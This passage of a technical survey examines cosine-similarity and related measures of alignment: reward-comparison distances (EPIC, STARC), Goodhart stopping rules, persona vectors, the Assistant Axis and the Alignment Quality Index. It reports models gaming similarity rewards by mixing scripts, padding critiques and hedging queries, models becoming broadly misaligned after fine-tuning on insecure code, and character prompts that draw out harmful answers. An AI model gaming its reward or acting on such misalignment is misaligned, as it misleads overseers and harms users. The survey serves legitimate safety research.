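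The model also gamed the reward by mixing Chinese and Tibetan. The encoder places sentences with the same meaning in the two languages close together, so a mixture can score well. The researchers added a reward of 1 for output in a single script and 0 for a mixture. They report no run with the cosine alone. When the reward combined BLEU and the cosine, leaving out the script check lowered the final similarity from 0.618 to 0.231.

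A reward based on cosine similarity does not always beat a cruder one. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) rewards a language model for continuing a text as the original does, and compares the two continuations by the cosine similarity of their activations. With this reward in a later training stage, the model averaged 17.5 on 12 tasks with long texts, slightly below the 18.0 it averaged with a reward for exact matches and slightly above the 16.9 it averaged without that stage.

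*DP-RFT* (2026) describes models that learn to write synthetic text resembling a private collection. When similarity was the only reward, the synthetic text's embeddings moved closer to those of the private texts, but the text was notably less useful for its purpose with both models tested. To counter this, the developers include a second reward tied to the prompt.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) documents a similar problem with a measure of overlap instead of a cosine. Its developers trained a model to write critiques like those of human reviewers. When the reward counted how many of the human points the model covered, the model wrote far too many points, and its benchmark results fell. A reward that also penalised superfluous points worked for longer, but the model eventually repeated identical critiques. The developers then had the similarity software check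 for repetition first.

An agent can also raise its score by staying on topic without pursuing the intended goal. In an example from *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), a user asked how the price of a Caribbean trip compared with that of a Las Vegas trip. The model wrote at length about Caribbean travel but never compared the prices. It was trained on a learned reward, not cosine similarity, but a cosine score would probably have rewarded the same answer if the embedding mainly captured topic.

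An agent that is unsure what the user wants can also hedge. *CoRe* (2026) describes a model that rewrites search queries for a video service and earns a reward when the rewritten query matches videos that users clicked. The model learned to add clauses naming several things the user might have meant. These clauses raised the reward because the relevance model gave slightly higher scores when the query and video shared words. The software scored only the part of each query within a length limit, so the reward did not reflect that queries were growing past it.

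## Comparing intents as reward functions

Text embeddings mix intent with topic and style, and only experiments can show how the angle between them relates to behaviour. The cosine has a clearer meaning when a developer writes intent as weights on known features, as in the earlier example of a delivery robot. The reward for a course of action ξ is then

R(ξ) = w · φ(ξ)

where φ(ξ) lists the features and w their weights. One course of action is better than another if w · (φ(A) − φ(B)) is positive, so the direction of w determines every preference. If the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction, an agent and an expert disagree about a share of pairs equal to the angle between their weights divided by 180 degrees.

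### Inferring weights from choices

People often can't state their weights. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) inferred them from people's choices between two trajectories (recorded or simulated courses of action). They chose this method because people find it hard to demonstrate some movements, such as those of a robot arm with many joints, or to put a number on how good a movement is.

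If a person prefers A to B and makes no mistakes, w · (φ(A) − φ(B)) is at least 0, so the answer rules out every weight vector on one side of a flat boundary. The software picks the question that should remove the most volume from the remaining set of weights. In a driving simulation, this found the desired reward faster than asking questions that weren't selected this way.

People do make mistakes, so researchers usually keep a probability for each weight vector instead of ruling any out. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, give the standard formula:

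p(w | answers) ∝ p(w) × p(answer₁ | question₁, w) × p(answer₂ | question₂, w) × …

Suppose the only candidates are (10, 1) and (10, -1), where the features are speed and safety. Suppose also that people choose the option they prefer 90% of the time. If the expert picks the safer of two equally fast routes, the probability of (10, 1) rises from 50% to 90%. A second such answer raises it to 98.8%. If the first question were instead about routes that differ only in speed, the probability would stay at 50%, because both candidates predict the same answer.

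Researchers then measure success with a cosine called the alignment metric. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) defines it as m = cos(w_true, ŵ), where ŵ is the probability-weighted average of the weight vectors. Computing m requires the true weights, which researchers know only in simulation, where they generate a random w_true and have a simulated person answer according to it. With real people, they can instead measure how well the learned weights predict choices held out of training, as *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) does alongside the cosine.

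Averaging can also hide uncertainty. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) notes that one well-chosen answer can make m equal to 1. With two features, the answer might leave a half circle of equally likely directions, centred on the true one. Their average points in the true direction, but individual directions are up to 90 degrees off. The paper therefore averages the cosines of the individual directions, which gives about 0.64 in this example.

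### A cosine of 0.98 and opposite views on safety

Let the expert's weights be (10, 1) and the agent's (10, -1). Their cosine is

(10 × 10 − 1 × 1) / (√101 × √101) = 99/101 ≈ 0.98

The angle is 11.4 degrees, so the agent and the expert would disagree about only 6% of randomly directed differences. But if every available route is equally fast, only safety matters, and the agent always picks the route the expert likes least.

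The cosine also depends on the units of the features. Suppose the second feature is the distance the robot keeps from pedestrians. A weight of 1 per metre is the same as a weight of 100 per 100 metres, so changing the unit rescales the second number in both vectors. This can change the cosine, but it doesn't change what either party would choose.

| Unit of distance | Expert's weights | Agent's weights | Cosine |
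|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | (10, 1) | (10, -1) | 0.98 |
| 10 metres | (10, 10) | (10, -10) | 0 |
| 100 metres | (10, 100) | (10, -100) | -0.98 |

The arithmetic is the same as for the free rescaling of learned embeddings, but here the developer knows the units and can correct for them, for example by correlating the rewards that the two sets of weights give to the same realistic trajectories. Suppose speed and distance vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 metre per second and 10 metres. Each feature then contributes equally to the variation in reward. The agreement about speed and the disagreement about distance cancel, so the correlation is 0 in any unit.

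### Different rewards, identical preferences

Even with agreed units, behaviour doesn't determine a unique reward function. Doubling all rewards leaves the agent's preferences the same, and so does changing the reward for a state it can never reach.

Potential shaping is a less obvious case. A developer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state and adds the change in potential to the reward for each step from s to s′:

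R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

As before, a is the action and γ discounts later rewards. For example, a robot can be in a hall or an office, and γ = 0.9. The plain reward is 1 for every step that ends in the office. The shaped reward uses a potential of 0 for the hall and 10 for the office.

| Step | Plain reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 0 |
| Hall to office | 1 | 10 |
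| Office to hall | 0 | -10 |
| Stay in the office | 1 | 0 |

The cosine between the two columns is only 0.5. But for a robot that starts in the hall, both rewards give a value of 10 to going to the office and staying there, 5.26 to moving back and forth forever, and 0 to staying in the hall. The potentials of later states cancel, leaving only the starting state's potential, which doesn't depend on what the robot does.

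Different rewards can also produce the same behaviour without being equivalent. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a user prefers state A to B and B to C, while the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. While A is reachable, the agent goes there, as the user wants, so its behaviour doesn't reveal the difference. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least favourite state.

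### EPIC, step by step

Gleave and colleagues introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores shaping and scaling. It has three steps:

1. Canonicalise each reward, which means converting all the shaped versions of a reward into the same standard form: C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]. E is the average over randomly chosen states S and S′ and actions A.
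2. Compute the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen distribution of steps, the coverage distribution.
3. Convert the correlation to a distance: D = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

If random states are drawn equally from the hall and the office, canonicalising either column of the table gives −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. The canonicalised columns are identical, so their correlation is 1 and their distance is 0. The distance is 0.707 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for exactly opposed rewards.

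The correlation in step 2 is a cosine after centring. If x and y list the two canonical rewards for equally likely steps, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages, then

ρ(x, y) = cos(x − x̄, y − ȳ)

Steps that are more likely count for more in the averages and in the cosine. EPIC is still a cosine score, but each entry of its vectors is the reward for one step, and canonicalising removes differences that can't affect the best behaviour.

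Gleave and colleagues illustrate this with two rewards on a small grid containing a cliff. The same path is best under both if every move succeeds, so a developer who compared trained agents might conclude that the rewards are equivalent. If the agent can slip, only one of the rewards favours a detour away from the cliff. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85.

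The researchers also trained agents in a maze where a point must get round a wall to reach a goal. The table gives each reward function's EPIC distance from the true reward, computed from three kinds of recorded movement. It also gives how much true reward an agent earned after training on that function. An agent trained on the true reward earned −5.19.

| Reward used in training | Random movement | Expert movement | Mixture | True reward earned |
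|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | -5.47 |
| Learned from choices | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | -5.57 |
| Learned by adversarial imitation, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | -27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | -30.4 |

Mirage is a reward function designed to defeat the measure. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one state, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. Random movement rarely reaches that state and the expert's movement almost never does, so the distance measured on either is tiny, but an agent trained on Mirage does badly. The mixture of random and expert movement reveals the problem because it often gets round the wall and then strays from the goal. As with the agents that learned to exploit a similarity reward, a test can't detect errors in states it leaves out.

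EPIC also limits regret, the true reward lost by optimising the wrong reward function. For the best behaviour under each reward, Gleave and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ 16 × K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ)

K measures how much more often a step occurs under the best behaviours than under the coverage distribution, and ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward. The limit can be very loose. In the two-room example, an agent that stays in the office repeats one step, which has a probability of a quarter under uniform coverage, so K is 4. An agent can lose at most 10, but the limit is below 10 only if the correlation exceeds 0.999.

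*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises the canonicalisation step because it draws states independently, so it can include moves that never occur, such as jumping across the maze. A learned reward may give meaningless values for such moves because its training data contained nothing like them. The paper proposes a distance called DARD, which uses the way the environment responds to actions.

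### STARC and what its bounds guarantee

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proves that a small EPIC distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to what the agent could have earned, because EPIC counts rewards that the agent can't influence.

Suppose a robot's reward is 10 for sun or −10 for rain, plus 1 for moving carefully or −1 for moving carelessly. A second reward scores the weather the same way but reverses the points for care. If all combinations of weather and care are equally likely, the correlation between the two rewards is 99/101, or 0.98 again, and the EPIC distance is about 0.1. Yet a robot trained on one reward always makes the worst choice under the other. Raising the points for weather to 100 reduces the distance to 0.01, but the robot's behaviour is just as bad.

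STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that avoids this problem. One version canonicalises with

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ is now drawn from the states that can actually follow action a, and V(s) is the total reward that some fixed behaviour would earn from s. Averaging over the possible next states makes the weather contribute the same to every action, and the V terms cancel it. Only the points for care remain, and they are exactly opposed. The software then divides each canonical reward by its size and measures the distance between the results.

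A STARC distance of 0 means that two rewards rank all possible behaviours in the same order, and the converse also holds. For other distances, Skalse and colleagues prove two bounds. If R₂ rates behaviour π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

J₁ is the total reward under R₁, and U is a constant that doesn't depend on the two rewards. The left side is the loss under R₁ from switching to behaviour that scores better under R₂. If the distance is small, no such switch can lose much of the available range, even if the agent is only partly trained. The other bound guarantees that some switch that doesn't lower the reward under R₂ loses at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d under R₁, where L is another constant. A large distance therefore means a real risk. EPIC has no lower bound of this kind, and two rewards can have a positive EPIC distance while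 ranking all behaviours identically.

The comparison is a little unfair to EPIC, which is designed to leave out how the environment responds to actions so that one number can cover many environments. Gleave and colleagues note that no distance could give a lower bound in every environment, since actions make no difference in some. STARC's guarantees apply to the environment for which the developer computed it.

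Skalse and colleagues tested how well the distances predict regret on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC version above. For a simulated robot arm with continuous movement, they had to estimate the distance from samples. The estimated distance from the true reward was 0.897 for a shaped version of it, 1.378 for a random reward and 1.706 for the negated true reward. These estimates rank the three rewards correctly, but a threshold based on the theory would have rejected the shaped reward, which is equivalent to the true one and has a real distance of 0.

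Published interpretations of STARC distances also need checking. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) halves the distance so that it runs from 0 to 1, and describes reward functions about 0.5 apart on this scale as roughly orthogonal. If the distance is the usual Euclidean one, two orthogonal unit vectors are √2 apart, so the halved distance is about 0.707 rather than 0.5.

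### Stopping before the true reward falls

The angle between two rewards can also show how long an agent can safely train on an imperfect reward, or proxy. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why training on a proxy can first raise the true reward and then lower it.

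The vector η describes an agent's behaviour by recording how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The total reward is the dot product η · R, where R lists the reward for each action in each state. Since an agent can't choose these frequencies freely, the possible vectors η fill a shape with flat faces. Two reward functions can be compared by projecting each onto the directions in which η can change and measuring the angle between the projections. This angle is a STARC distance.

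Training initially moves η in the direction of the proxy reward, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two is below 90 degrees. When η reaches a face of the shape, it can only slide along that face, and this new direction may point away from the true reward. Each further turn adds to this risk, while a smaller angle between the rewards reduces it.

The stopping rule follows from this. Suppose the developer knows that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, and the next training step makes an angle β with the proxy. In the worst case, the step makes an angle of β + θ with the true reward and lowers it if that sum exceeds 90 degrees. This happens when cos β < sin θ, so training should stop once

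(gain in proxy reward) / (change in η) < sin θ × ‖projected proxy‖

For a cosine of 0.98, sin θ is about 0.2. Even with a proxy this close, the developer should stop when a step gains less than about a fifth of what a step of the same size could gain in the proxy's own direction.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds with random rewards and proxies at various angles. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but the agent lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because the rule is designed for the worst true reward within the angle. The rule also requires a correct upper limit on the angle. If the developer underestimates θ, the agent can do as badly as it would without the rule. A cosine between two text embeddings can't be used to find θ, because it doesn't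 measure an angle between rewards.

### When the exact weights don't matter

Researchers have since questioned whether matching weights is the right aim. For example, three routes might have speed and safety features of (1, 0) for A, (0.95, 0.95) for B and (0, 1) for C.

| Expert's and agent's weights | Cosine | Expert's choice | Agent's choice | Share of the expert's best reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
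| (10, 1) and (10, -1) | 0.98 | B | A | 95.7% |
| (1, 3) and (3, 1) | 0.60 | B | B | 100% |

The agent with the lower cosine is the one that chooses the expert's route. Because of this kind of mismatch, *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) compares the best path under the learned weights with the user's best path. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) uses the share in the last column, called relative reward, because a cosine below 1 doesn't directly show how well a robot will behave. But relative reward depends on which options are available. If route B closes, the expert with weights (1, 3) chooses C, while the agent with (3, 1) chooses A and earns a third of the best reward.

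Ellis and colleagues apply this criticism to the questions that the software asks. Standard methods try to reduce uncertainty about every weight equally, including weights that affect few realistic choices. For example, a robot that will drive in a warm city doesn't need many answers about driving on ice. Their method lets the developer choose a measure of agreement between rewards, such as EPIC or the ranking of trajectories. The software then asks the question whose answer should leave the remaining candidate rewards in closest agreement on that measure. In simulated tasks and a test with language data, this method was up to 85% better than the standard one at learning rewards that carry over to new settings.

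### GIFT and the paintbrush

A reward can also fail in a new setting because it refers to the wrong things. Someone who packs a paintbrush may want the robot to pack art supplies, but the robot may learn only to pack paintbrushes. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, address this in three steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, compares demonstrations that the person prefers with ordinary movements in the same scenes, described through features such as the distance between objects. It writes down the intent that explains the difference, for example "pack art supplies".
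2. In a new scene, the model uses that intent to match each object to a training object with the same role, or marks it as irrelevant. Moulding clay counts as a paintbrush, and a toothbrush is irrelevant.
3. The robot evaluates possible movements with its original reward, a weighted sum of features, as if the clay were a paintbrush.

The researchers compared GIFT with matching objects by the cosine similarity of their image or text embeddings. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, GIFT was best at predicting which of two movements the person would prefer. It beat the next best method by 20% on packing a backpack and filling a drawer, and by 7% on placing a mug and sweeping up a spill. Both kinds of embedding placed the toothbrush and a broomstick close to the paintbrush, but the clay far from it. Changing the cosine threshold only exchanged one kind of error for another,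 even when the researchers used the test answers to choose it. The same language model also did worse without the inferred intent, so its general knowledge doesn't explain the whole gain.

Amin and colleagues, however, checked the inferred intents using the cosine similarity between texts. The inferred intents were closer to the true ones than a generic statement such as "the human prefers to move objects" was. This check is weak because a reversed intent, such as keeping art supplies out of the bag, might also pass.

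The method depends on inferring the intent at the right level of generality. If the model wrote "set aside painting supplies" instead, the clay would become irrelevant. GIFT does not yet estimate its own uncertainty or decline to answer. The paper bounds the error in reward by a constant times the total dissimilarity between new states and their matches, but the software treats every accepted match as perfectly similar. The bound is then 0 even when a match is wrong, so it does not account for errors from a mistaken intent.

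### What a text embedding lacks

Each of these comparisons relies on a reward function, which ranks outcomes. No comparable rule derives a ranking from a plan's embedding, so a developer can't use the angle between two plans' embeddings to limit how much the expert might lose.

Skalse and colleagues also had a complete list of the changes to a reward that preserve the ranking of behaviours, so canonicalising can remove them all. The equivalent step for text would give all paraphrases of an intent the same vector and give different intents different vectors. The encoders in Frias's audit are far from this, since they often placed a reversed instruction closer to the original than they placed a paraphrase. Projecting onto possible behaviour requires knowing what the agent can do, and two plans alone don't provide that either.

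An agent that runs on a language model usually has no written reward function to compare. A developer could instead ask the agent and the expert to choose between the same pairs of outcomes, infer from their choices how much weight each gives to different features of the outcomes, and correlate the resulting rewards over realistic cases. But the developer would have to list the features in advance, and both sets of weights would omit any feature not on the list. If the list for an email assistant covered speed and accuracy but not deleted messages, an agent that deletes mail could still match the expert perfectly.

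## Comparing directions and representations inside a model

Researchers usually compare a model's activations with a direction that represents a trait, such as caution or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They score a new response by how far its activations lie along that direction. A human expert has no activations in the model's space, so the reference vector has to be computed from the model's own activations on examples the expert chose.

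### From contrasting examples to a direction

*Persona Non Grata* (2026), which tests the safety of models that play characters, describes how to make a direction for each of five personality traits:

1. Write 200 pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair shows a high level of the trait and the other a low level. Match the two for length, topic and sentence structure.
2. Run every sentence through the model and record the activation at its last token (a word or part of a word) in a chosen layer.
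3. Subtract the low sentence's activation from the high sentence's.
4. Average the 200 differences and divide the result by its length.

In symbols, with N pairs,

d = (1/N) × Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻), v = d / ‖d‖

Averaging the differences gives the same result as averaging each group and subtracting one average from the other. The method uses −v for the low end of the trait, which assumes that careless behaviour is the exact opposite of careful behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a variant that makes a separate vector for each end.

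As with the desired-minus-undesired score for texts, the subtraction removes only what the two groups share, so the sentences have to match apart from the trait being measured. Suppose the three entries of an activation record topic, caution and length. If careless examples average (6, 0, 0) and cautious examples, which are also longer, average (6, 4, 3), the difference is (0, 4, 3), which normalizes to v = (0, 0.8, 0.6). A short cautious response at (6, 4, 0) then scores 3.2 along v, while a very long careless one at (6, 0, 6) scores 3.6.

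### Projection and cosine

Those scores are projections. For a direction v of length 1,

projection = h · v, cosine = (h · v) / ‖h‖

The projection keeps the length of the activation, and the cosine discards it. Let v be (1, 0):

| Response | Activation | Length | Projection | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 5 | 3 | 0.600 |
| B | (5, 12) | 13 | 5 | 0.385 |

B contains more of the trait, so its projection is higher. Its cosine is lower because it also contains much more of everything else.

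Adding the shared component described earlier, a vector m, to every activation adds m · v to every projection, so the ranking by projection stays the same, but the ranking by cosine can change. If m is (0, -12), A becomes (3, -8) with a cosine of 0.351, and B becomes (5, 0) with a cosine of 1, which moves B above A. However, a projection of 5 has no fixed meaning, because activations differ in length from layer to layer and model to model.

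*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) compares the projection with two other measures. For each response, a second model rates from 0 to 100 how strongly the text expresses the trait and extracts the decision, such as how many dollars the first model gives away in a sharing game. This separates what the activations indicate from what the first model writes and does.

### Persona vectors

Anthropic researchers and their collaborators introduced persona vectors in 2025. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, their software needs only a plain-language description of a trait. It collects activations for responses with and without the trait, averages each set, and subtracts one average from the other to get the vector. Developers can then monitor the trait, or change it by steering, which means adding a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model writes. A negative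 multiple suppresses the trait. The original work covered traits such as sycophancy and the tendency to make things up, and used the vectors to detect changes in character after further training.

Later work applied the method more widely and found limits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) examined 53 traits in openly available models. In its case study of a vector for evil, the behaviour appeared as an ordinary persona direction in one model but acted as a safety-sensitive policy in another, where the standard method could not recover it. The method can therefore fail to find a direction for a trait that the model has. *VSPO* (2026) notes that steering depends heavily on how researchers build the vector, which layer they choose and how strongly they apply it, and that one vector may affect several attributes.

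### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how closely three open chat models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) keep to the helpful assistant character that developers train them to play. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under each of five instructions, giving 1,200 responses. They discarded responses that did not fit the role and averaged the activations from the rest into a role vector. The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the model's ordinary answers minus the average of its role vectors.

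The researchers use cosines to compare the axis with trait vectors. In Qwen, vectors such as "transparent" and "grounded" point towards the assistant end, while "enigmatic" and "subversive" point away from it. The researchers then use projections onto the axis to follow simulated conversations, running 100 of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. The models stayed close to the assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

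Part of this drift reflects the topic. Lu and colleagues could predict 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis from an embedding of the user's latest message alone. Requests to write in a particular author's voice also moved the model away from the assistant, although doing so is what the user wants. A developer who treated the projection as an intent score would therefore give the model a worse score for complying.

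To test the link with harm, Lu and colleagues started 2,750 conversations with different roles and questions, then followed each with 440 harmful requests. The position of the first response correlated with the rate of harmful answers at between 0.39 and 0.52 in absolute value, accounting for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Responses at the assistant end very rarely led to harmful ones. Position is less informative far from that end. For example, the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

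The researchers also changed the activations directly. Their method, activation capping, clips the projection at a lower limit τ:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

If v is (1, 0), h is (3, 4) and τ is 5, the formula changes h to (5, 4). It doesn't change activations whose projection onto v is already at least 5. Lu and colleagues tested capping on prompts that tell a model to play a character willing to help with harmful requests. Without capping, the three models gave harmful answers to 65.3% to 88.5% of these prompts, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of request without a character. Capping cut the rate by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their overall performance on four benchmarks. They chose the layers and the limit using these same tests, so the benefit on new prompts may be smaller.

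### Directions in broadly misaligned models

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code also began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked unrelated questions. This emergent misalignment mostly disappeared when they presented nearly the same code as material for a security course. The two sets of examples differed mainly in implied intent, so emergent misalignment is a useful test for internal measures of intent.

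In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for a relevant structure in a 14-billion-parameter model before any such fine-tuning. The model read the same response twice, once after being told the speaker was reckless and once after being told the speaker was careful. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf extracted four main directions in each of four subject areas and measured how much these sets overlapped, on a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (spanning the same space).

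Persona directions from different subject areas had an average overlap of 0.513, or 657 times the value for random directions. Directions for writing style overlapped at 0.801, more than 1,000 times the random value, so the comparison with random directions makes the persona result look stronger than it is. A better test is whether the persona directions mainly capture style. Combined across the four areas, they overlapped with style at 0.182 and with topic at 0.097, so most of what they capture is neither.

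Nadaf also computed the cosine between the direction in which fine-tuning first changes the model's weights and the direction of weight change that most increases the model's preference for misaligned answers over aligned ones.

| Training material | Cosine with the misaligned direction |
|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| Harmless chat | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code with prompts and answers no longer matched | 0.0316 |
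| Random direction | 0.0000029 |

Insecure code scored high compared with a random direction, but harmless chat scored higher. The measure picked up intent only when the content was the same. Insecure code pushed further towards misaligned answers than identical code framed as educational in 69% of 75 groups of prompts, and the average difference was about 7% of the level they shared. Even this difference did not predict the answers the models gave after training. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers in 1.8% to 5.2% of cases, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version.

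The interventions had much larger effects. When Nadaf removed the persona directions from the activations throughout a fine-tuning run, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced misaligned answers in up to 45.4% of cases. But removing the persona directions during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so these directions represent more than broad misalignment.

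Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used cosine similarity to find the parts of a network responsible for emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each copy, they computed a direction by taking the average activation for misaligned answers and subtracting the average for aligned answers to the same 50 prompts. They then looked for attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, whose output raised the original model's cosine similarity with this direction. The same three heads ranked in the top five for all three copies.

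The researchers tested whether the heads matter by replacing the output of each copy's top five heads with the original model's. The second column shows how much fine-tuning had raised the cosine in the layer they examined.

| Fine-tuned on | Rise in cosine | Misaligned answers | Top heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 0.076 | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 0.087 | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
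| Sports | 0.073 | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

In every copy, replacing the top heads worked better than replacing random ones, although the test used only nine prompts. The cosine rose by less than 0.1 in models that gave misaligned answers about 40% to 50% of the time, so a threshold such as 0.8, borrowed from text embeddings, would be useless here. The cosine rose more in the medical model than in the sports model, but the medical model gave fewer misaligned answers. Haseeb and Tahir warn that their direction may encode the content or style of the answers, and they use it to guide the search, not to measure misalignment.

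*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared the three main directions of activation change for insecure code with the three for toxic text. The second direction for code closely matched the first for toxic text, which the paper takes as a sign that the same internal direction governs alignment in both cases. However, comparing nine pairs makes a match more likely, and a match alone doesn't show that the direction governs alignment.

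*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts more doubt on the whole phenomenon. In its experiments, a few aligned examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but this was largely an effect of response length in the training data. Once the lengths were similar, the models could become misaligned and realigned repeatedly. The paper found only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of misalignment. Response length could distort a trait direction in the same way, as in the example of the long careless response.

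### The Alignment Quality Index

Borah, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Refusals*, propose the Alignment Quality Index (AQI), which measures how well a model's activations separate safe material from unsafe material. One version starts with a cosine in every layer:

1. Average the activations of responses known to be safe to get a reference vector r.
2. For a new prompt and response, take the activation hₗ in each layer l and compute sₗ = cos(hₗ, r).
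3. Turn these scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. Multiply each layer's activation by its weight and add the results, which gives one pooled vector.
5. Repeat this for many safe and unsafe cases and measure how far apart the two groups lie.

For step 3, the researchers prefer a function called sparsemax to the softmax described earlier, because sparsemax sets small weights to exactly 0. Cosines of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 become weights of 0.65, 0.35 and 0 with sparsemax, and 0.46, 0.34 and 0.21 with softmax. Some of the published weights are too large for the softmax formula. With 32 layers and cosines between -1 and 1, softmax can give one layer at most 0.19 of the weight, but the reported averages for two late layers are 0.52 and 0.35. The software presumably scaled up the cosines before applying softmax.

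Another version learns fixed layer weights to separate safe and unsafe responses, so the method itself creates some of the separation.

Step 5 combines two standard measures of how well points form groups. With N points in two groups, let D be the distance between the group averages and W the sum of the squared distances from each point to its own group's average. The Xie–Beni index (XBI) is low for tight, distant groups, and the Calinski–Harabasz index (CHI) is high for them. For two groups of equal size,

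XBI = W / (N × D²)

CHI = (N − 2) × N × D² / (4 × W)

AQI = λ / XBI + (1 − λ) × CHI

where λ is usually 0.5. Suppose two safe cases lie at 4 and 6 on a line and two unsafe ones at -1 and 1. Then D is 5, W is 4, XBI is 0.04 and CHI is 12.5, so AQI is 18.75.

Borah and colleagues combine the two indices because one is supposed to detect local overlap and the other global separation. But for two equal groups, substituting the first formula into the second gives CHI = (N − 2) / (4 × XBI), so the indices contain the same information. The published values don't follow this relation. For a batch of 128, the paper reports an XBI of 0.097 and a CHI of 18.2, while the formulas give a CHI of about 325 for two equal groups with 128 points in total. The appendix defines AQI differently, as a product of powers of the two indices, and gives another formula for XBI. As with CLIPScore, readers need to know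 which version produced a score.

The researchers validated AQI against two scores based on what models write. One, G-Eval, uses GPT-4 with a rubric for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the other comes from language models acting as judges. All the models tested were versions of Llama-2-Chat 7B, and the scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | AQI | G-Eval | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on preferences between answers | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
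| Trained with human feedback on helpfulness and harm | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Trained on examples without a safety signal | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| First model, tested with hostile prompts | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

All three scores rank the models in the same order, but the comparison covers only three models, one of them tested twice. When the scores disagree, Borah and colleagues trust AQI. For example, adding a phrase such as "for educational use only" to unsafe prompts raised G-Eval from 0.32 to 0.81 but AQI only from 0.34 to 0.42. They take this as a sign that AQI detects misalignment hidden by the wording. It could also mean that AQI hardly responds to a real change in the answers, and we can't tell which is right from the scores alone.

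The choice of prompts is a bigger problem. Most of the safe prompts are general-knowledge questions, such as which planet is called the Red Planet, while the unsafe ones ask for help with violence, fraud or hate speech. A model that represents only topic would separate the two groups well. Borah and colleagues acknowledge that topic can produce misleading groups and that scores from different models aren't directly comparable.

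Even with matched topics, separation would show only that the model can distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones. A model that always helped with harmful requests could have the same AQI as one that always refused, because swapping the labels of the two groups leaves both of its component indices unchanged. Borah and colleagues also suggest using AQI during training, but training a model against an internal measure can make that measure less reliable as evidence.

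### Similar structure without shared goals

Subtracting or comparing activations entry by entry makes sense only within one model or between closely related models. When two systems' vectors have different numbers of entries, or their entries don't correspond, researchers instead compare how each system represents inputs relative to one another.

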